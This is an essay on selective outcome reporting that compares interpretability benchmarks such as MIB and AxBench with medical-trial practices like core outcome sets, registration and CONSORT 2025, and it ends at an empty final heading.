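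*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a much wider gap. It compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with a rival, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where its circuits averaged about 0.24 and MAttr's about 0.92. If the paper had reported only one of these metrics, either method could have looked clearly better, depending on the metric chosen.

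A fixed test can still favour methods that resemble it. Attribution patching quickly estimates the importance of each connection, using either average activity or activity from a contrasting prompt. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) was 0.29 with averages, 0.03 with contrasting prompts and 0.75 for random circuits. Contrasting prompts did better on all 11 combinations of task and model that Arad and colleagues list, but MIB also uses contrasting prompts to score the circuits. The results do not show which version would do better if the scoring used averages.

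MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a network stores a piece of information, called a causal variable. When a model adds two numbers, one variable might be whether to carry the one. Researchers copy the supposed variable from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and count how often the answer changes as it should.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to find the directions in a network's activity that carry a variable, did best of the original methods. SAE features did no better than individual neurons. On identifying a city's continent in Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 75% across layers, selected neurons 68% and selected SAE features 64%. Arad and colleagues report averages across layers for both neurons and SAE features in 12 comparisons, and neurons scored higher in all 12. When each method is judged on its best layer instead,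 SAE features scored higher in three.

Two new versions of DAS entered in the competition raised the continent score to 83% and 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that one of them is flexible enough to find features that the network does not contain, so a higher score may not mean a better explanation.

The circuit track also leaves out much of what researchers mean by an explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing circuit benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components but not whether anyone can say what those components do. For example, MIB could not have settled the dispute over group operations, because the teams disagreed about the algorithm.

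### Steering against prompting and other simple methods

Researchers had often tested steering on small sets of tasks and without comparing it with prompting the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. The concepts came from lists of labels for SAE features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". For each concept, a language model wrote some training texts that expressed it and others that didn't.

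The first task is to detect whether a text contains the concept. The second is to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. For steering, another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept ($c$), its relevance to the instruction ($i$) and its fluency ($f$), and the overall score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but an answer with a 0 on any rating scores 0, so a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" until the text makes no sense. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

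| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

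Difference in means takes the average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This simple calculation beat SAEs at both tasks. SAEs also steered very badly in absolute terms, with an average score of 0.165. The lowest score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of the answers failed completely on at least one of the three ratings.

The table also shows why one measure cannot replace another. Linear probes were among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. Using the training texts to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but didn't help with steering. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the features chosen this way, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

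Wu and colleagues also had a stake in the results because they introduced one of the ranked methods, ReFT-r1, in the same paper. ReFT-r1 was the best of the steering methods that act on the model's internal activity, but it still lost to prompting, which makes the ranking more credible. Ranking one's own method would nevertheless be a conflict of interest in a medical core set.

### Whether AxBench underrated SAEs

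Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' result. Software had written the labels, which tended to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. If a feature labelled "bridges" responds to the word "golden" instead, steering with it will fail even if the SAE has another feature that represents bridges well.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better selection of SAE features largely solves the problem. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag, kept the best 50 matches and steered with those. On several of the websites, these features scored about the same as AxBench's published figure for LoRA, but still below prompting.

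The comparison with LoRA is indirect because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts and took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, so theirs were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also kept only the concepts for which they found a good feature, whereas methods on AxBench had to attempt every concept on its list. Their results show that SAEs can steer some concepts well, while AxBench tests how well SAEs steer a typical concept from an automatically labelled list.

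Jørgensen and Hansen also object that AxBench used one steering strength for all features. This seems to be mistaken, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's own test of 100 randomly chosen features with the original labels largely agreed with AxBench. The low scores therefore look reproducible, and the dispute is mainly about whether those features and labels gave SAEs a fair test.

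Fixed scoring made this argument easier to have, because both sides could cite the same numbers. A core set for steering would also need a rule for choosing the features, or researchers could improve their results by dropping the concepts that SAEs represent badly.

### What an AxBench score means in 2026

Newer methods have outscored the original leaders. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to imitate the internal effect of a prompt, and reports scores above prompting on two of AxBench's four subsets. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instructions. AxBench's separate ratings show this drop, which the overall score partly hides.

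LoRA's score has also risen. Wu and colleagues reported about 0.64 for it on Gemma-2-2B, but *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 on 500 AxBench concepts with the same model. A simpler method that only shifts the model's activity reached 0.867. The newer paper used fewer training texts for each concept and tuned each method on the steering score, so the set-up may explain as much of the improvement as the methods do. A new method could look better or worse than LoRA depending on which paper's score is the baseline.

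Some papers use AxBench's scoring without its concepts. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports AxBench results for six kinds of learning task, from remembering to creating. Its method's score of 1.399 on "evaluate" tasks can't be compared with the averages in the original AxBench paper, which are all well below it, because the concepts are different. The paper's comparisons with rival methods on the same tasks are still useful.

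### Whether the benchmarks agree

Across the benchmarks, methods that learn from labelled examples usually beat SAEs, which learn without labels. DAS beat SAE features on MIB, several supervised methods beat them on AxBench, and a version of DAS did best in the original RAVEL tests. Karvonen and colleagues used a method related to DAS as a reference point for RAVEL. It scored 0.87, while a widely used SAE later scored 0.71 in Chanin's audit.

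This agreement is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be, because Atticus Geiger co-wrote RAVEL, MIB and AxBench and also helped develop DAS. Supervised methods also have an advantage when a test supplies the concepts and the labels. SAEs are supposed to help when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, and these tests largely don't cover that situation.

SAEBench and MIB also use the name RAVEL for different tests. SAEBench uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates and averages two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. MIB uses only cities and reports how often an intervention has the expected effect. SAEBench also selects features differently from the original RAVEL. A score of 0.71 on SAEBench's version therefore does not mean a method would score 71% on MIB's.

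These benchmarks don't reliably show whether one's ranking of methods predicts another's. MIB scores circuits, AxBench scores steering, and few methods can be scored on both. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces another set of tests for steering methods, so the number of possible comparisons between benchmarks keeps growing.

### How much of a benchmark researchers report

There seems to be no published count of how many recent papers on new methods report a benchmark's full set of scores, but the 2025 competition gives some indication. Arad and colleagues list results for five of the submitted circuit methods on 11 combinations of model and task. One method has results for nine combinations, and the other four have results for three each. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited memory or computing time may explain the gaps, so the gaps are not evidence that anyone hid bad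 results. But readers still can't tell how those methods would have done on the larger models.

Individual papers also vary in how much of a benchmark they use and report. *Slaying the Hydra* covers all twelve of its combinations and reports both CPR and CMD, although its method loses on one of them. *Steer Like the LLM* uses half of AxBench's subsets. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests its method on MIB with Llama-3.1 and reports only the best-performing of several variants, which gives the new method extra chances to outscore the others. It takes the other methods' scores from the original MIB paper. Reusing scores this way saves a great deal of computing and is one of the main practical benefits of a shared benchmark.

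For 2026, BlackboxNLP invited researchers to recheck published interpretability results instead of competing for the highest score. They could strengthen the baselines, remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, try other models or add new measures. The organisers said they welcomed negative results. Such checks can reveal a weak baseline or a fragile result that a benchmark score would not, but participants choose which papers to examine.

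## Which kinds of selective reporting a core set would stop

Most forms of outcome switching in medical trials have counterparts in interpretability, and a core set would stop only some of them. A researcher drops an outcome if she publishes her circuit's good CPR (the score for doing the task) and leaves out its poor CMD (the score for matching the full model). A core set that listed both scores would prevent this. But she could also try several variants of her method and publish both scores for only the best one, which would comply with the core set and still make the method look better than it is.

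### Forms and remedies

In the table, a remedy "stops" a practice if a researcher who follows the remedy's rules can't engage in it, and "exposes" it if a reader could discover it by comparing the paper with a dated plan. The last two rows go beyond outcome switching because they concern which cases a researcher tests rather than what she measures.

| In a trial | In an interpretability paper | Core outcome set | Reporting format | Pre-specification |
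|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A metric with a poor result is missing | Stops it for metrics in the set | Little effect | Exposes it |
| Demotion or promotion | A poor main metric moves to the appendix, or a good minor one to the abstract | No effect unless the set names a main metric | Helps if authors must declare the change | Exposes it |
| New primary outcome | The main metric is one the researcher added after seeing results | No effect, since sets allow additions | Helps if authors must declare the addition | Exposes it |
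| Changed timing | Results come from the most favourable layer or training checkpoint | Stops it only if the set fixes the layer or requires all of them | Shows the layer, but not the others she tried | Exposes it |
| Changed definition or instrument | The researcher changes the kind of ablation or the formula | Stops it only if the set fixes both | Shows the method, but not the others she tried | Exposes it if the plan is detailed |
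| Favourable patients | Prompts on which the method works | Stops it only if the set fixes the prompts | Shows the prompts, but not the ones she discarded | Exposes it if the plan names the prompts |
| Individual success stories | Hand-picked features | Stops it only if the set requires a random or complete sample | Shows how she says she chose them | Exposes it if the plan has a sampling rule |

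A core set that names only domains is therefore a weak remedy, because a circuit researcher could still choose whether to report the 83% or the 50% from the earlier faithfulness example. Each further choice that the set fixes prevents another kind of selective reporting in the table, but also makes the set harder to agree on.

A reporting format could ask authors to list every metric, layer and prompt set they tried, but readers would have no way to check that the list was complete.

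Pre-specification covers the most rows in the table, but only for what the researcher writes in her plan. A core set would ensure that the plan included outcomes such as stability.

### Eight metrics on three layers

A hypothetical paper shows how much room a core set can leave for selective reporting. It compares a new steering method with an old one on eight metrics at three layers, giving 24 scores. Each score is the new method's lead over the old one, measured in standard deviations, which express how much the lead typically varies by chance. The new method has no real advantage, so the scores average zero. If they are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 24 will be about 1.95 on average.

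| What the author chooses after seeing the results | Average value of the score she stresses | Chance that it exceeds 1.96, a common threshold for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and layer | 1.95 | 46% |
| Metric only | 1.42 | 18% |
| Layer only | 0.85 | 7% |
| Neither | 0 | 2.5% |

Suppose a core set requires all eight metrics and names one as the main metric, but lets the author choose the layer. She can pick the layer that gives the best result on the main metric, and that metric still gains about 0.85. The other seven metrics will average zero at that layer, because she did not choose it based on their results.

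If the set names no main metric, she can do better by choosing the layer with the highest of the 24 scores, reporting all eight metrics at that layer, and putting the 1.95 in the abstract. The core set doesn't lower her best score. It only requires her to report seven others beside it, and the average of all eight will be about 0.17. A careful reader would see that the method has one good result and seven unremarkable ones, but someone who read only the abstract would not.

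Leaving other choices open has the same effect as leaving the layer open. Three layers and three kinds of ablation would give nine versions of the main metric, and the best of nine averages about 1.5. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the figures in the middle column would all fall by about 29%.

The easiest remedy here is to require papers to report all eight metrics at all three layers. The author has already computed these 24 scores, and a full table would show the 1.95 among roughly equal numbers of positive and negative results.

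### Whether core sets have reduced selective reporting

Williamson and colleagues expect core sets to reduce the risk of outcome reporting bias because trial reports "will always include presentation of their findings for the core outcomes". This reasoning from the design of core sets holds for the outcomes on the list if investigators comply, but no study seems to have tested directly whether selective reporting falls after a core set appears. Such a test would compare protocols with papers before and after the set appeared, and check whether core outcomes went missing less often than other outcomes over the same years.

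The arthritis study by Kirkham and colleagues can't settle the matter because it recorded which outcomes appeared in papers without comparing them with the trials' plans. It also counted every component of a composite score as measured, even when the paper gave no separate result for it. One investigator who had not reported the full set told Kirkham and colleagues that his team had measured a core outcome but forgotten to report it.

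Indirect evidence suggests that outright omission of planned outcomes is the smaller part of the problem. In *Avoidable waste of research related to outcome planning and reporting*, Yordanov, Dechartres and colleagues (2018) examined 290 systematic reviews, each with a table of the outcomes its authors considered most important. Of the 2,711 trials in the reviews' main comparisons, 78% were missing from at least one pooled analysis of those outcomes. To find out why, Yordanov and colleagues looked up the plans of the more recent trials. They found a registry entry or protocol for 156 trials, which together lacked usable results for 461 important outcomes.

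| Reason | Missing outcomes |
|---|---|
| The investigators had not planned to measure the outcome | 282 (61%) |
| They reported it too incompletely for reviewers to pool | 98 (21%) |
| They had planned it but did not report it | 34 (7%) |
| Other reasons, such as no events to count | 47 (10%) |

A core set would mainly affect the cases in the first row of the table. Five of the paper's authors, serving as an expert panel, judged 221 of the 282 unplanned outcomes critically important, and thought investigators could easily have measured 182 of those at no extra cost. This is a good argument for core sets, but it concerns gaps in the evidence more than selective reporting.

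The 7% probably understates selective reporting, because it counts only outcomes that were left out completely and misses those that were demoted or promoted. Some investigators may also have measured and then dropped outcomes they never registered. For another 122 trials without a public plan, Yordanov and colleagues could not tell whether the investigators had dropped an outcome or never planned it.

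The argument from design also fails if researchers know about a core set and don't follow it. *Factors associated with reporting of the Prevention of Falls Network Europe (ProFaNE)* examined 85 trial reports that cited a core set of five domains for research on falls in older people. The median report covered two of the five domains.

In *Core outcome sets and trial registries*, Clarke and Williamson (2015) propose combining core sets with pre-specification. Registries would prompt investigators to name their core set and could fill in its outcomes automatically. If the paper then omitted one of those outcomes, reviewers would know that the team had promised to measure it. The proposal is sensible, but Clarke and Williamson both help to run the COMET Initiative and offer no data on how well it works.

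### Registration and the fall in successful heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

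Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If those teams had been free to call that outcome primary, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin warn that their comparison can't show what caused the fall. Registration and publication date coincide completely in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, so new treatments had less to add. NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators started most of the earlier ones. A switch to tougher comparison treatments is a less likely explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

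Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their tables began before 2000. Twelve of those began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so they can't have been registered before they started. Those 12 teams may have fixed their outcomes in a protocol, but registering a trial before publication is weaker protection against selective reporting than registering it before the first patient enrolls.

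The later trials also relied less on indirect measures such as blood pressure or artery width, which treatments can often improve without saving lives. By a rough count from the same tables, 16 of the earlier trials had a primary outcome of this kind, compared with four of the later ones. This doesn't explain the fall, because trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks also found benefits less often, in seven of 14 trials before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

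Outcome switching probably doesn't explain all of it either. To do so, it would have to have produced a false success in about half of the earlier trials. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, the median share of trials with any discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%, and only about half of the discrepancies that researchers could judge favoured statistically significant results. Switching may have been more common before registration, and seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. But Kaplan and Irvin did not compare the earlier papers with the trial protocols, so they have no direct evidence that any of the 17 successes came from a switch.

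Very large trials in general often have low success rates. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration may well have contributed to the fall in success rates among the heart trials, but it is unknown by how much.

### What CONSORT 2025 requires

A plan achieves little if readers can't see it. EQUATOR Network's *10. Changes to trial protocol*, a guide to one item of the CONSORT reporting format, cites two comparisons of protocols with papers. Primary outcomes differed between protocol and paper in 62% of 102 trials in one comparison and 40% of 48 trials in the other. None of the 150 papers mentioned a change.

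CONSORT's current version tries to connect the paper to the plan. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out 30 items, which they chose after a three-round Delphi survey that began with 317 participants. On outcomes, authors should report:

- the registry, the trial's number and the date of registration
- where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan
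- important changes after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses that were not pre-specified, with reasons
- a full definition of each pre-specified primary and secondary outcome
- a result for each of these outcomes in each group, with the size and precision of the effect
- which additional analyses they had planned and which they had not

Authors don't have to use a core set, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that they say whether their outcomes belong to one. It also divides the definition of an outcome into five elements. The middle column below follows one of its examples, and the last column shows what a circuit researcher might write.

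| Element | Depression trial | Circuit study |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Depression | Faithfulness |
| Measurement | Total score on a named depression scale | Gap between the raw scores for the right and wrong names, with mean ablation outside the circuit |
| Result for each case | Change since the start | The circuit's gap on each prompt as a share of the full model's gap |
| Summary | Share of patients whose score at least halved | Median over all prompts |
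| Time point | Eight weeks | Final training checkpoint |

A plan with this much detail would make it hard to redefine faithfulness later. For example, it would specify whether to divide first or average first, which made a large difference when Miller and colleagues rescored a published circuit.

The change-reporting rule allows honest revisions. EQUATOR Network gives a real example similar to the earlier case of the heart trial with too few deaths. The trial's leaders added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease, instead of extending the follow-up. They explained the change in the paper.

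There is some evidence that CONSORT improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which 25 of 27 checklist items were reported more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in those that didn't. They add that this can't prove cause and effect, since journals that endorse CONSORT may be more careful anyway. Endorsement also doesn't guarantee compliance, as COMPare found in five journals listed as endorsing CONSORT.

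### Pre-specification in exploratory research

Much interpretability research begins without a hypothesis. A researcher might look through thousands of SAE features before noticing one that seems to respond to flattery. She could not have named that feature in advance, so a rule against publishing unplanned findings would keep her from reporting a useful discovery.

CONSORT allows authors to report unplanned analyses if they label them. The researcher could likewise present the feature as an exploratory finding. She would then need to pre-specify only a second test, in a plan that names the feature, new prompts, the metric and the result that would count against her interpretation.

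She could also pre-specify a rule for making a choice. Some trials have adaptive designs, in which investigators decide beforehand how they will change the trial as results come in, for example by dropping a treatment group. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might plan to try three layers on half of the prompts, then score only the best layer on the other half. AxBench chooses steering strength in much the same way.

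In the example with 24 scores, this would remove the false advantage if the chance differences came from the prompts. If they came from training, a method that scored well by chance in one training run would probably also score well on the new prompts, so the researcher would have to repeat the training with new random seeds.

Interpretability experiments are also much faster than trials, which makes a dated plan less convincing. A researcher can finish a small study in an afternoon and register the plan the next morning, and nobody could tell from the date. Hidden test data, such as MIB's, give better protection if the organisers limit the number of attempts. But fast experiments also make it practical to run and publish every reasonable combination of choices, as Mahale did for GPT-2 small, though this would take far more compute on a large model.

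Reviewers can add unplanned results too. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed the researchers behind 258 trials in leading medical journals. Only 3% said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, but 36% had been asked for additional analyses. Most complied, and about half of those asked said they wanted to avoid rejection. In 77% of these cases, the published paper did not identify the extra analyses as unplanned. Only 29% of those invited responded, so the true figures could be quite different.

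In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Authors then have less reason to search for a metric that makes their results look good, and reviewers can ask for extra tests before the plan is final. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tried a version of this in 2020 and 2021, inviting authors to submit proposals for review before running their experiments. The format best suits confirmatory studies, such as a test of whether a published circuit also appears in other models. It would be awkward for researchers who are still looking for something to test, and a slow review could leave them with a plan for a model that few people still use.

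## Whether researchers use core sets once they exist

A core outcome set can reduce selective reporting only if researchers measure the outcomes on it. In most areas of medicine where anyone has checked, few trials measure all of them. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched articles citing 337 core set publications for studies of how many trials had measured the recommended outcomes. They found 26 such studies, covering only 17 sets. Fourteen of the studies concerned rheumatology, and none concerned cancer, which has more core sets than any other disease area.

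### How often trials measure the whole set

The share of trials that measured every outcome in the core set ranged from 0% for chronic gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers had assessed this share for 11 of the sets, and for eight of those at least one study found it was 20% or less. The 82% figure comes from a study that covered only 50 trials and excluded any trial without a patient-reported outcome, but larger samples have given figures almost as high.

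Full use is a demanding standard because a trial that measures eight of nine outcomes counts the same as one that measures none. Among trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99% measured pain but only 7% measured how patients got on with other people, so at most 7% could have measured the full set.

Longer sets are also less likely to be used in full simply because they contain more outcomes. If each trial had a 90% chance of measuring each outcome, independently of the others, full use would be $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ for a set of seven outcomes and $0.9^{18} \approx 15\%$ for a set of 18. In practice, length reduces full use by less than this, because trials that measure one core outcome tend to measure the others too. In one sample of 22 psoriatic arthritis trials, the rates for the six individual outcomes would imply full use of 47% if the outcomes were measured independently, but 59% of the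 trials measured all six.

*Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* (Shorey, Williamson and Dodd, 2025) examines the registry entries of trials for two diseases whose core sets were new in 2018. Of 19 trials of hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, 12 planned to measure all six core outcomes. None of the 24 trials of bronchiectasis, a lung disease, planned to measure all 18 outcomes in its set, and only one planned to measure all five that the developers had marked as priorities.

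*Assessing the uptake of the core outcome set in randomized controlled trials* (Beerman, Dean and colleagues, 2025) compared 433 trials of coronary artery disease with a set of 23 outcomes published in 2015. No trial listed every outcome that applied to it. Before 2015 the average trial listed 11.5% of the set, and the share did not rise significantly afterwards. These percentages somewhat understate uptake, because they were calculated out of 23 even when some outcomes could not apply, such as surgical wound infection in a trial that only tests a drug. But death from any cause matters in every heart trial, and only 41% of the trials listed it.

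The table combines these results with some that Hughes and colleagues collected. Some figures are for outcomes that investigators planned to measure, and others are for outcomes they reported.

| Core set | Number of outcomes | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis (drug trials) | 7, or 8 in trials of a year or more | 81% |
| Hidradenitis suppurativa | 6 | 63% |
| Psoriatic arthritis | 6 | 24%, and 59% in a later sample |
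| Osteoarthritis | 3, or 4 in trials of a year or more | 45% in one study, 14% in another |
| Ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine | 6 or 9, depending on the kind of drug | 20% |
| Hip fracture | 5 | 12% |
| Falls in older people | 5 | 3% |
| Spinal cord injury | 1 | 3% |
| Gout | 5 for acute gout, 9 for chronic | 5% for acute gout, 0% for chronic |
| Bronchiectasis | 18 | 0% |
| Coronary artery disease | 23 | 0% |

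The two osteoarthritis studies covered overlapping years but different treatments, and one used trials from a registry while the other used trials from the published literature. An uptake figure therefore depends partly on which trials the researchers count.

Trials in prestigious journals don't seem to do better. *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials* (Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues) examined 95 trials published in late 2019 and early 2020 in the five journals that COMPare had monitored. Only two reported using a core set, although a potentially relevant set existed for 31 of the others. *Review finds core outcome set uptake in new studies and systematic reviews* (Williamson, Barrington and colleagues, 2022) concludes that uptake is low in most areas of research. These low figures are more credible because Paula Williamson, who co-wrote most of these studies, chairs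 the COMET Initiative and so has reason to hope for high uptake.

### Why rheumatoid arthritis is different

Uptake of the arthritis set was already rising before the set was published in 1994, perhaps because rheumatologists were coming to agree anyway. The COMET Initiative puts uptake at 60% to 70% in 2009. *A methodological approach for assessing the uptake of core outcome sets* (Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson, 2017) found the full set in 116 of the 143 completed drug trials that had results, or 81%, and estimates that uptake took more than 20 years to level off. The researchers could find no results for another 46 completed trials. Of those, 65% had planned to measure the full set, compared with 76% of the trials with results.

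The set explains only part of these figures. Kirkham and colleagues (2013) compared trials from before and after 1994. Among trials of disease-modifying drugs that lasted less than a year, the share measuring every outcome in the set rose from 27% to 85%. Investigators had often measured tender joints, pain and physical disability before the set existed, and the largest increases were in swollen joints and the two global assessments. The average number of clinical outcomes per trial barely changed after 1990, so investigators were not just measuring more outcomes overall. Of 24 investigators who knew about the set and used all of it, 21 said it directly influenced their choice, though only about half of those contacted replied.

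Full use was also easy to achieve. Rheumatologists have a standard way, called the American College of Rheumatology criteria, of combining the seven core measures to decide whether a patient has improved. Kirkham and colleagues counted any shorter trial that used these criteria as measuring the full set, so an investigator could comply by choosing the criteria rather than deciding on each measure separately.

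The length of the list can't explain the difference in uptake between rheumatoid arthritis and other conditions. The spinal cord injury set has a single outcome and only 3% uptake, and the sets for hip fracture and falls are shorter than the arthritis set. Hughes and colleagues found no relationship between length and uptake in their 2021 review. A very long list probably does reduce uptake, since no trial measured every outcome in any of the sets with 18, 19 or 23 outcomes, but shortening a list does not ensure that anyone uses it.

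Agreement on instruments doesn't seem to be essential for uptake either. Arthritis trials kept using different instruments for the same outcomes, and the hidradenitis set reached 63% uptake while researchers were still working out how to measure its outcomes. Arthritis researchers did have at least one workable instrument for every outcome, though, and some core sets lack that.

The influence of regulators is better supported. The US Food and Drug Administration recommended the arthritis outcomes in 1996 and the European Medicines Agency did so in 1998, and uptake rose soon afterwards. *Industry funding was associated with increased use of core outcome sets* (Kirkham, Bracken and colleagues, 2019) found that 80% of industry-funded trials planned to measure the full set, compared with 60% of other trials. We would expect this difference if companies followed the guidance to get their drugs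 approved. Rehabilitation trials, by contrast, don't lead to drug approval, and among those lasting less than a year, none of 47 measured the full set before 1994 and one of 27 did afterwards.

But 60% is still far above the figure for most core sets, so regulators can't be the whole explanation. Uptake also rose in small samples of trials of alternative therapies, from two of 13 to seven of eight. In osteoarthritis, uptake fell over time, and Hughes and colleagues note that different regulators recommended different outcomes, which may have contributed.

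Shorey and colleagues suggest that an organised research community could explain why the hidradenitis set did better than the bronchiectasis set. An international group supports the hidradenitis set and is choosing its instruments, while bronchiectasis has no such group. Rheumatology has OMERACT, the network whose first conference in 1992 led to the arthritis set, but OMERACT also contributed to the sets for gout, ankylosing spondylitis and osteoarthritis, which investigators used much less.

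Rheumatoid arthritis had all of these advantages, along with two decades for uptake to grow. Too few sets have been assessed to tell how much each factor contributed. Uptake of the other sets might also grow with time. The median arthritis trial took almost five years from its start to publication, so a count of published trials mostly reflects decisions investigators made years earlier.

### Why researchers don't use them

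Many investigators don't know that a relevant core set exists. In the 2013 survey, nine of 13 arthritis investigators who had run drug trials without the full set had been unaware of it when they designed their trial. *A survey of knowledge, perceptions and use of core outcome sets* (Bellucci, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) asked investigators in all areas of medicine about barriers to using core sets. The most common answers were poor knowledge of core sets (69%) and difficulty finding a relevant one (68%). Only 62 of the 1,913 people contacted responded, and they probably knew more about core sets than the rest.

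However, researchers who know about core sets do not always use them in full. Of the 21 people in that survey who had worked on a trial with a core set, only nine said the trial had used all the outcomes in the set. Hughes, Williamson and Young (2022), in *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators*, interviewed 13 lead investigators of British trials for which a core set was available. Twelve had already heard of core sets, but only seven of the 13 had used the relevant one in full. Three had used part of it and three had not used it.

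The interviews suggest why. Some investigators saw a problem of "territory", in which people who have developed their own measures resent a set that leaves them out. One said that many clinicians in their specialty felt that outsiders had written the set. Others worried about burdening patients with long, repetitive questionnaires or relying on an outdated set. One asked who decides that a set is obsolete when a rival group wants to replace it.

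Cost matters most when one outcome is much more expensive than the others. To use the full core set, arthritis trials that last a year or more must add radiographs, which cost money to produce and to read reliably. After 1994, 85% of shorter trials of disease-modifying drugs used the full set, but only 53% of longer ones did. Kirkham and colleagues found seven drug trials that did not use the full set because they had not measured joint damage.

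Some core sets include outcomes that nobody has agreed how to measure. *Core outcome sets and trials of nutrition and metabolism interventions* (Reintam Blaser, Davies and Bachmann, 2025) describes a core set for trials of nutrition in intensive care. Its developers called infection essential but could not agree on an instrument for it. They made an instrument compulsory only for survival, mainly because they doubted that every trial could manage the others.

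Investigators may also think a set isn't meant for their trials. Two who had run non-drug arthritis trials told Kirkham and colleagues that the set was designed for drug trials or had little relevance to rehabilitation. Its developers did write it for drug trials. Low uptake outside a set's intended area may therefore reflect sensible choices.

### What funders, registries and journals have tried

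In January 2012 the UK's National Institute for Health Research began advising applicants to one of its main trial programmes to include established core outcomes unless they had a good reason not to. It also directed them to COMET's database. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* (Hughes, Kirkham and colleagues, 2019) examined 95 applications for trials that researchers had proposed themselves. At least 36 applicants had looked for a core set. A suitable published set existed for 24 applications, and seven of those (29%) included it.

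The study doesn't compare these applications with any from before 2012, so it can't show how many of the seven would have used a core set anyway. The advice was easy to ignore. All 47 applicants who completed a survey said they had consulted the guidance, but 11 had not searched for a core set. Two others searched the database and reported finding nothing relevant, although Hughes and colleagues found a core set for the condition in each application.

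Comments from the funding board had more visible effects. Twelve applicants changed at least one outcome after receiving them, and six of these applicants changed their primary outcome. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a board member could search for a core set while discussing each application. Mental health funders have gone further by requiring particular questionnaires.

So far, registries have been more useful for measuring uptake than for increasing it. Kirkham and colleagues estimated uptake of the arthritis set at 77% using only the registry and its linked publications, close to the 81% they found through a wider search. None of these studies tested Clarke and Williamson's idea of registry prompts.

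The effect of journals is similarly uncertain. The lead investigators interviewed generally accepted prompts from journals and funders, and one said that journal support had encouraged their team to use a core set. But no study here compares journals that ask for core sets with journals that don't. The 2022 review by Williamson and colleagues calls for research on whether any of these measures work. *Using behavioral science to increase core outcome set use* (2024) identifies techniques that might change investigators' behaviour, but these are also still proposals.

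Investigators would have a stronger reason to use core sets if the people who pool trials asked for the same outcomes. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has been slow to do this. According to *Study found increasing use of core outcome sets in Cochrane systematic reviews* (2024), only 7% of its reviews in 2019 cited a core set when choosing outcomes, and a relevant set existed for another 29%. Reintam Blaser and colleagues give a more recent figure of 13%.

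### What this suggests for interpretability

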